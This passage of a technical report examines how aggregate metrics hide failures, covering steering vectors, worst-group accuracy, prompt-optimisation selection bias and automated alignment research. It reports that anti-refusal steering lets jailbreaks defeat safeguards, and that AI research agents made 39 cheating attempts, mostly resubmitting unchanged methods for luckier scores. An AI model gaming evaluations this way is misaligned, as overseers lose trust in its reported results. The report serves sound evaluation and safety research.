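In Braun's thesis, steering vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, but not always on the same inputs. The per-input effects of vectors from the prompt with five worked examples correlated negatively with those of many other types. An input that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore respond correctly to another vector for the same behaviour, which makes it harder to list the problem inputs in advance.

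### Why some behaviours steer badly

Braun traced the differences between datasets to the geometry of the training activations. Write $\Delta_i$ for the activation difference on training pair $i$, so that $s$ is the average of these differences. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel, and $s$ is shorter than a typical $\Delta_i$. The ratio

$$M = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}{\lVert s \rVert} \ge 1$$

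equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It was about 2 for the datasets that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in good and bad datasets, so the disagreement in direction seems to matter more.

The second predictor was separation. Braun projected the activations onto the line along $s$ and measured the distance between the two groups' means in units of the groups' typical standard deviation. Where the groups overlapped, steering had a smaller mean effect and pushed a larger share of inputs the wrong way.

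New prompts changed the vectors considerably but not how reliably they steered, so Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction that represents them well. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one question format. A coherent internal representation of a behaviour might cause both the tidy geometry and the reliable steering.

### Steering against excessive refusal

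Steering can also improve the behaviour it targets while damaging a related one. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), studied models that refuse too much, for example by declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering was meant to make the models help with such harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples and scoring generated text. Either the training data or the method itself explicitly protected refusal of harmful requests.

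They then added jailbreaks, prefixes written to get around a model's safeguards, to the harmful requests. Combining 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests gave 2,500 test inputs. The table shows one method, PartialOR, on Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the direction associated with false refusals, makes it perpendicular to the one for genuine refusals, and then removes it.

| Measure (0 to 1, higher is better) | Unsteered | Change |
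|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests, same source as training | 0.84 | +0.09 |
| Answers harmless requests, different source | 0.43 | +0.57 |
| General knowledge | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics | 0.45 | +0.02 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks | 0.55 | −0.25 |

The six changes average +0.065, so a combined score would have shown an improvement. Even a separate safety score would have looked acceptable if it had covered only plain requests. With jailbreaks, safety fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell by 0.19 to 0.30, which Goyal and Daumé report as a relative drop of 35% to 55%.

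The proposed explanation is that a jailbreak makes the activations of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests also encourages compliance with the disguised request. A plot of activations in one Qwen model supports this, but it is not a causal test.

Steering can also have the side effect of making a model better at refusing harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added steering vectors during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. Steering against hallucination cut the attack success rate on Qwen 2.5 14B from 91.2% to 6.3% on one safety benchmark. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers probably weakened the model's refusals, so steering may mainly have prevented that damage.

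Steering against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, gave mixed results. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while unsafe compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so they would not have revealed any of these shifts. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

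### Whether a wrong-way shift is a severe failure

When steering lowers $m$, the model often still favors the desired answer, but less strongly. If $m$ falls from 6 to 4, the model still gives that answer about 98% of the time. Like the harm rate in the image tests, the wrong-way share does not measure the size of each loss. The shares of 29% to 43% therefore show that steering is unreliable, but not how often it causes harm.

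An evaluator would need generated text to decide that. They would have the model answer the same prompts several times with and without steering, have judges score the answers without knowing which were steered, and count the inputs on which the behaviour reversed. The judges would have to separate neutral replies from those that show the opposite behaviour, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) does, because a model steered towards honesty that becomes evasive has failed less badly than one that starts to lie. The evaluator would also need to grade the harm in each reversed answer.

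In the closest published test, *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used multiple-choice questions to choose steering settings for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On new questions of the same kind, these settings moved the probability of the target answer a mean of 12.4 points in the intended direction. Raj then had the models write free answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

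| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended. Steering against hallucination slightly increased hallucination in written answers, the opposite of the multiple-choice result. The differences are small, and Raj did not check the judge against human ratings. The scores are also means, so they do not show the share of prompts on which behaviour reversed.

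Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of three answers before judging because at least one answer in each set kept running past the length limit, even after Raj raised it. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steered against refusal and five when steered towards hallucination. Raj reports these exclusions, but a reader who saw only the mean scores would miss the most obvious breakdowns.

So far, the jailbreak results are stronger evidence of severe failure than the shares of inputs pushed the wrong way, because Goyal and Daumé scored how harmful the models' responses were.

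### Predicting and screening out the failures

Defenders of steering can reply that a developer doesn't have to use a vector where it is likely to fail. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this idea on six newer models and 38 multiple-choice datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with the strength of the steering effect was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation.

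Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, obtained even higher rank correlations, from 0.86 to 0.91 on five models, using 24 closely matched sets of simple completions. Billa's check applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and records how often the correct next word already ranks first. Across a more varied group of tasks, the correlation was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero. The check may therefore be less useful for a developer comparing very different behaviours.

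These checks predict how well a behaviour will steer on average, but not which inputs will move the wrong way. Even in the six datasets that steered best in Braun's thesis, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. Rejecting the worst datasets would be worthwhile, but a substantial share of inputs in the remaining datasets would still move the wrong way.

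Other methods vary whether or how strongly they steer for each input. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several, including CAST, which steers towards refusal only when the activations match a chosen pattern, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength. Such methods could avoid many unnecessary interventions. But if jailbroken requests produce activations similar to those of harmless requests, a filter based on those activations may misclassify them too. Goyal and Daumé also warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

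Another option is to repair the vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that the part of a vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the intended behaviour, but that removing any single known direction does not do this reliably. This fits the results for PartialOR, which protects one refusal direction and still lost 0.09 to 0.25 in safety under jailbreaks, depending on the model. A convincing test of a filter or a repaired vector would report the wrong-way share among the inputs that are still steered, and would include attacks that its developers did not use to build it.

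## Worst-group accuracy: overlooked subgroups and noisy minimums

Researchers who suspect that an average hides a failing group often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups they list. But a failure can affect a group that nobody thought to list, and small changes in the lowest of several scores may be mostly noise.

### Waterbirds and the origin of the measure

Worst-group accuracy became a common measure through research on spurious correlations, patterns that help a model on its training data but do not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many training images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

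*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard research example, a dataset called Waterbirds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with a land or water background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images, so a classifier that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time on them but wrong about every waterbird on land.

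Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, and 56 images have little influence on that average. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the loss and $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. A low worst-group loss also keeps the average loss low when the mix of groups changes, because the average loss on any mix cannot exceed the loss on its worst group.

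In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) list published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 72.6% with ordinary training and 91.4% with group DRO. When they retrained only the last layer of a network, they got 51.0% and 65.4%, so worst-group scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. They also tested prediction sets, in which a classifier returns several labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets included the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Giving each group its own threshold raised the worst group's figure to about 85% without retraining.

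In 2021, the WILDS benchmarks extended this kind of testing to realistic data, such as tumour images from new hospitals and online comments that mention different religions or ethnic groups. WILDS and group DRO made worst-group accuracy the standard target for research on spurious correlations.

### What more than 10,000 models had shown by 2023

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. The results are now dated because they describe image classifiers and language models much smaller than today's.

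The specialised algorithms produced consistent gains on two kinds of problem, spurious correlations and classes of very unequal size. They helped little when an attribute was rare in the training data, and not at all when it was missing. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. On NICO++, some combinations of object and setting had no training images. Group DRO reached 31.1% there and ordinary training 35.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. These figures come from the hardest setting, in which the algorithms had no group labels and used the classes instead.

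Relying on averages did the most harm when Yang and colleagues used them to choose which version of a model to keep. Across six datasets, the version chosen by overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15.0 points below that of the best available version. On CheXpert, the gap was 30.9 points. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the average gap to 1.8 points.

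They also found that on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. A model that flags more X-rays as abnormal will catch more disease in a neglected group, but it may also raise more false alarms. A model with a good worst-group score can therefore still fail in another way.

Results on patient data were less encouraging. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found no method that consistently beat ordinary training. The estimates were imprecise because many patient groups were small and had few of the outcomes the models were meant to predict.

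### Subgroups missing from the list

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on data from a new source. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting one accuracy against the other gives points close to a rising line. Many take it as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice, since relying on them should raise a model's accuracy on the familiar data and lower it on the new data.

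*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the pattern can reverse within a large part of the new data. Its method, OODSelect, searches for such parts without group labels.

They first trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and measured each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data, $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$. They then recorded which of the $d$ new examples each model classified correctly. The search gives each new example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to solve

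$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d} \; \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\Big)^2$$

where $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is each model's accuracy on the weighted examples. The first term makes the correlation across models as negative as possible. The second keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen size $S$. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search for many sizes and reported the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

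| New data | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
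| Photographs (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column gives the correlation on the same number of examples, chosen simply because most models got them wrong.

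In the chest X-ray test, 1,800 models learned from four public collections to distinguish images with an abnormal finding from images without one, and were then tested on images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were also more accurate across all the new images, but they tended to be less accurate on the 55,000 selected images, which made up 77% of the total. Both results hold because the gains are concentrated in the remaining 23%. A model that loses 1 point of accuracy on the 77% still improves overall if it gains about 3.4 points or more on the rest.

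Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. These diagnoses only loosely describe the selected images. One pleural category appears in 68% of them but also in 61% of all the new images, so a hospital that listed it as a group to check would find only part of the problem.

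MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes the result more strongly, reporting that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. But a correlation of −0.46 across models is a tendency, with many exceptions. It also reflects how the models rank, not how badly they fail. On the tumour slides, every model still did better than chance on the selected subset.

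### Could the search have found these subsets by chance?

A search over so many possible subsets of the 71,433 images will always find some in which the better models do worse, because it could collect the images that those models happened to get wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this mainly by splitting the models. They selected examples with 60% of the models, tuned the search with 20% and measured the correlations with the remaining 20%. Accidental errors in the first set of models would not recur in models the search had not used. In a further test on the X-rays, they selected images with some families of network and measured the correlation with others. The reversal weakened but did not disappear. Random subsets of the sizes in the table kept correlations of 0.79 or more, and subsets selected separately at different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict.

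These safeguards work better for some datasets than for others. On VLCS, the correlation is −0.23 when taking the hardest photographs and −0.33 with the search, a difference too small to separate the two given standard errors of 0.16 to 0.18. For the slides from hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so the reversal probably depends on a minority of models with extreme accuracies. The evidence is most convincing for the chest X-rays and online comments. For a slightly smaller X-ray subset of 45,000 images, or 63%, the two correlations are −0.91 and −0.93.

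Even for these datasets, the search held out models but not images. It showed that new models of the same kind repeat the pattern on the selected images, but not that patients at another hospital would include a similar group. Labelling errors could also cause a stable reversal, because a better model disagrees with wrong labels more often and is then marked wrong. The comparison with the hardest examples doesn't rule this out, since nearly every model gets those examples wrong.

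The reversal may also be specific to models trained on these datasets. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the task, the correlations on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models' earlier training data may have included all the images, or both sets may be equally unlike that data.

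### A bound on every subgroup above a given size

Another approach avoids both the list of groups and the search through thousands of models. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a single model could do on any subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. The evaluator chooses the attributes $Z$ that may define a subgroup, such as age, race and income. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's expected loss for people with attributes $Z$. The worst-case performance is

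$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big]$$

where $Q$ runs over every subgroup of at least the chosen size, including those defined by combinations of attributes.

There are infinitely many such subgroups, but the worst one consists of the people with the highest expected losses, added in descending order until they make up the share $\alpha$. Their mean loss is the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$, the tail average defined earlier, here taken over the highest losses instead of the lowest scores.

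Suppose that age and race divide patients into ten groups of equal size. A model has an error rate of 5% in eight of them, 20% in the ninth and 40% in the tenth, for an average of 10%. The error rate is 40% for the worst subgroup containing 10% of patients, 30% for the worst containing 20%, and 15% for the worst containing half. An evaluator who accepts error rates up to 15% can therefore certify the model for every subgroup that contains at least half of the patients, but not for smaller ones. Li and colleagues call this smallest acceptable size a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better.

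The expected loss $\mu(Z)$ can't be observed directly, because each patient yields only one loss. Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the loss from $Z$. They then average the highest predictions on the rest of the data and correct for errors in the second model. In one of their examples, a model predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and its errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set $\alpha$ to 5%, the share of patients in the smallest of these groups.

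The bound depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. If $Z$ omits the attribute that causes the failures, the bound can look reassuring even when the model does badly on a group defined by that attribute. If $Z$ contains the complete input and the correct answer, the worst subgroup is the set of errors. Any classifier with a 10% error rate then has a subgroup of 10% on which it is always wrong, which is true but uninformative. The method is most informative between these extremes, when an evaluator knows which attributes matter but not which combinations of them do.

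Listing more groups would also catch more failures, but the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten such attributes define 1,024 groups, so a test of 10,000 patients would have an average of about ten patients in each. With so few patients per group, the lowest of the 1,024 accuracies would almost certainly be very low, even for a model that is equally accurate for every group.

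### The best of 36 prompts

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much this kind of noise affects reported gains in worst-group accuracy. They studied prompt optimisation, in which software rewrites the instructions to a language model, tests many versions and keeps the best. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, had to detect toxic comments that mention any of eight identities (CivilComments), contradictions in ten genres of text (MultiNLI) and toxic comments in six languages.

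They scored each group by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two possible answers. If $\hat a_g(S)$ is the measured balanced accuracy of prompt $S$ on group $g$, and $S_0$ is the original prompt, the gain that a typical paper would report from $N$ new prompts is

$$\hat\Delta_{\max} = \max_{i \le N}\Big[\min_g \hat a_g(S_i) - \min_g \hat a_g(S_0)\Big]$$

The formula selects twice from noisy measurements, once for the best prompt and once for the worst group, which introduces a systematic error called selection bias. If 36 prompts are equally good, some will score too high by luck and others too low, and the prompt with the highest score is probably a lucky one. Its measured gain is then positive even though its true gain is zero.

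To measure the effect, Marchenko and Somov redrew the test examples at random 4,000 times and recalculated every prompt's gain. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain, which left only noise, and recorded the largest remaining value in each redraw. The average of these values is the gain to expect from chance alone.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
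| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain in worst-group accuracy (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain from chance alone (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Probability of a gain this large by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the roughly 2.7 points expected from chance alone. The 95% intervals for individual gains extend about 2.5 points to each side, which implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. The highest of 36 independent noisy values lies on average about 2.1 standard errors, or 2.7 points, above their true mean. A paper that reported only the best prompt would present this noise as an improvement for the worst-off group.

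The new prompts changed the model's answers, mostly by making it stricter or more lenient. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes changed significantly for 31 of the 36 prompts, rising for 14 and falling for 17. But no prompt significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five made it worse.

Such a shift can raise the WILDS version of worst-group accuracy without a real improvement, because the metric counts toxic and non-toxic comments about the same identity as separate groups. One prompt raised accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Black people by 22 points but lowered the share of toxic comments detected for the same identity from 82.4% to 60.8%, so balanced accuracy hardly changed (67.7% against 67.9%).

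### A real gain that the minimum hid

The minimum can also understate an improvement. In the six-language test, Amharic had the lowest score under the original prompt. The table shows the effect of one prompt written by GEPA, an optimiser that revises prompts in response to errors.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Original prompt | GEPA prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 72.1 | 78.2 | +6.1 |
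| German | 77.7 | 74.5 | −3.2 |
| Arabic | 79.9 | 79.1 | −0.8 |
| Hindi | 81.9 | 85.7 | +3.8 |
| English | 92.1 | 93.9 | +1.8 |
| Russian | 97.2 | 96.0 | −1.2 |
| Lowest language | 72.1 | 74.5 | +2.4 |

Amharic gained 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 10.1. The worst-group figure rose by only 2.4 points because German became the lowest language, and that rise is not significant. German's loss could be due to chance, since it isn't significant after correction for testing six languages.

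Greater strictness does not explain the Amharic gain. Marchenko and Somov also tried one-line edits that only changed how readily the model called a comment toxic. The model detected 76% of toxic Amharic comments with the best of these edits and 85% with the GEPA prompt, at almost the same false-alarm rate.

A second GEPA prompt raised the lowest language score by 3.4 points and the Amharic score by 5.5. Someone who wanted to raise the lowest score would choose this prompt, but someone who wanted to help Amharic speakers would choose the first. The gain in the minimum cannot exceed the gain of the group that started out worst, so reporting both figures shows whether that group improved by more than the minimum did.

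### How the number of groups changes the result

Splitting a test set into more groups leaves fewer examples in each. To isolate this effect, Marchenko and Somov kept the same MultiNLI examples and model answers but assigned the examples to groups at random. Of 22 optimised prompts, 17 showed a significant gain when all the examples were in a single group, but none did with ten random groups.

The quality of the prompts and the average size of the measured differences did not change. The intervals widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups, so they were about three times as wide with ten groups as with one. A paper that reported no significant worst-group gains with ten groups might therefore have reported many with two, using the same data.

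Which group is worst can also be uncertain. When Marchenko and Somov redrew the CivilComments test, the group that had been worst for a typical prompt stayed the worst only 47% of the time, compared with 91% on MultiNLI and 93% in the six-language test. They also split each test in half and checked whether differences between prompts had the same sign in both halves. On CivilComments, 60% of the detectable differences in the minimum over groups did, compared with 89% for the mean. Replacing the minimum with the average of the worst quarter of groups, a form of CVaR, raised the share to only 68.5%.

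Noise also lowers the minimum score. In Octadion and colleagues' tests with separate thresholds, prediction sets included the right label about 90% of the time on average across the four groups, as intended. The lowest group's rate was 86% to 88%, about what noise alone would produce.

This noise matters for claims about gains of a few points, but it would not hide a collapse like the fall from 80% to 8% in this report's first example. Each CivilComments group had about 400 test comments, which gives its score a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a fall of 72 points is 30 times as large. The minimum is therefore much better at detecting a collapse in a listed group than at showing that a method has slightly improved accuracy for the worst-off group.

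### Gains that disappeared on other models

Four prompts significantly improved accuracy on the group that had started out worst, two for Amharic and two for the MultiNLI genre "verbatim". Marchenko and Somov ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the original prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and did poorly on mostly the same groups.

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
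|---|---|---|---|
| First GEPA prompt, Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Second GEPA prompt, Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE prompt, verbatim | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA prompt, verbatim | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains held on either model. Three of the eight results were significant losses, all on MultiNLI. Selection bias would shrink a gain towards zero on a second measurement, but would not turn it into a significant loss. The prompts had probably adapted to Gemma's particular errors. A company that optimised a prompt for a neglected group and later replaced the model could therefore leave that group worse off than with the original prompt.

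### Seven checks for a worst-group gain

Marchenko and Somov condensed their findings into seven checks.

| Check | Question | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metrics without groups | Do the prompts change the model, and do they improve it overall? | Balanced accuracy and worst-class accuracy on the whole test |
| 2. Random groups | Would random groups give the same result as the real ones? | The same comparison with examples grouped at random |
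| 3. Selection baseline | Is the best gain larger than chance would produce? | The number of prompts tried, the average best gain from chance, and its 95th percentile |
| 4. Group stability | Is the worst group still the worst when the test examples change? | How often it stays the worst in random redraws |
| 5. Number of groups | Does the finding depend on how finely the test is divided? | The number of groups and the width of the intervals |
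| 6. Initially worst group | Has the minimum moved to another group and hidden a gain? | The gain of the group that started out worst, next to the gain in the minimum |
| 7. Model transfer | Does the gain hold on another model? | The same group's gain on a second model, and the difference from the first |

The first six checks need only the answers an evaluator has already collected. The seventh requires new queries to a second model, which cost less than $2.50 per benchmark in this study. The third check matters most to readers, who cannot interpret the published gain without knowing how many prompts were tried. Authors often omit that number when they describe only the winning prompt.

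The evidence for the checks comes from three yes-or-no tasks with equally sized groups, and the transfer result is based on four prompts. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before their follow-up experiments. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. They cite this record as one reason to run the checks on actual results instead of relying on expectations about how a benchmark will behave.

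## Automated alignment research: a combined score that one regression sets to zero

A worst-group score stops strong groups from compensating for a weak one, but it depends only on the lowest result. An average can instead use every result but fall to zero if any of them gets worse. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) uses such a score to judge training methods devised by AI agents. The work was done during the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme at the AI company Anthropic.

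The scoring rule was unusually important in this study because the agents proposed about 1,600 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues consider the task comparatively safe to automate because benchmark results, rather than fallible human judges, determine whether a fix works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that even correct results from automated alignment research could be wrongly combined into overconfident safety assessments.

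### How the study tested each method

The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that clearly had the problem. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score.

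The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. Another benchmark, hidden from the agents, tested whether an improvement carried over to new material. Three capability benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

The last test was an audit with Petri, a tool that uses an AI model to invent scenarios meant to provoke the failure. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and an AI judge rated the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10 (most severe). Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to pick which of the leading methods to audit, so the audit was the only test that played no part in choosing the method.

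### The share of the gap closed

For each benchmark $b$, let $s_b^0$ be the untrained model's score, $s_b$ the trained model's score and 1 a perfect score. The method closes this share of the gap to perfection:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

A share of 1 means a perfect score, 0 means no change and a negative share means a regression. When the score is an accuracy, $c_b$ is the relative reduction in errors. In the 20-split example at the start of this report, the rise from 80% to 88% closes 40% of the gap, while the fall from 80% to 8% gives a share of −360%.

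The overall score for $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean of the shares, with a veto:

$$S = \begin{cases}\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n} & \text{if every } c_b > 0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score needs an explicit rule that any negative share sets it to zero, because two negative shares would otherwise multiply to a positive number. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to reward methods that improve every benchmark. Shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. A benchmark that barely improves also greatly lowers the score, since shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20. In the 20-split example, the arithmetic mean of the shares is +20% and the score is 0.

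One of their side experiments shows the rule's value. It concerned prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Agents that could see their score on only one benchmark found a method that closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed −11.9% of the gap on a second benchmark and 2.0% on a third. The mean of the three is about 20%, but the full rule would have given the method zero. The hidden benchmark would not have exposed the problem, because the method closed 69.4% of the gap on it.

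### Results on the ten failures

| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The figure for sycophancy is low because progress was uneven across benchmarks. The winning method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third. The arithmetic mean would have been about 36%.

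For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents did more than fit the visible tests, although some hidden benchmarks were very similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used other games from the same collection, and for privacy it used another part of the same benchmark.

The audit results were less uniform. Chen and colleagues report that the chosen method did better than the untrained model on "almost every" combination of failure and conversation length. There are 30 combinations for the small models and 30 for the larger models on which they repeated the audits. The exceptions appear only in charts, and the text doesn't name or count them. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe the larger models' harm ratings as at or below the untrained model's, which could include ties. A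 list of the exceptions would be more useful than the summary to a reader looking for failures.

A positive score did not guarantee a better audit result either. Among the deception methods with positive scores, one near the bottom of the ranking had a mean harm rating of 8.1, significantly worse than the untrained model's 7.5. The winning method's rating was 5.7, no better than the 5.4 of a method in the middle of the ranking. In a separate sycophancy run that accepted only novel ideas, the best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% in the ordinary run at a similar stage. But in the audits it did worse than the method from the ordinary run and only slightly better than no training.

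### The best of roughly 150 methods

Chen and colleagues warn that each winning score is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it is biased upwards. This matters most for their comparison with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But people submitted only one to seven ideas per failure, so luck had far fewer chances to raise the best human score. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

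Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitoring system found 39 cheating attempts, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One such resubmission ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, though none became a reported result.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a public summary of the study, gives an average of 85% for deception across several runs, compared with 82% in the main one, so the search consistently finds high-scoring methods. Averaging does not remove the bias, because each run's result is also the best score found in that run. Scoring the ten winners again on fresh questions would give a fairer estimate.

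The geometric mean amplifies noise when one share is close to zero. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and has no real effect on the third, where the untrained model scores 50%. With 200 questions, about the average in the study, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If luck raises the third score by that much, its share becomes 7% and the overall score jumps from 0 to 38%. With 25 questions, the minimum that Chen and colleagues allowed, an equally lucky result would give 55%. Any measured share of zero or less sets the overall score to zero, with no test of significance, so about half of the methods with no effect on a benchmark will avoid a zero by chance.

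### What the score leaves out

The rule ignores how severe a regression is. If accuracy on the last of the 20 splits fell from 80% to 79% instead of to 8%, the score would still be 0. This does little harm when the score is used only to choose a method, since a method with either drop would be rejected in favour of one that improves everything. But someone deciding whether an existing system is safe enough to keep using, or which rejected methods are worth repairing, needs the separate shares, including the negative ones.

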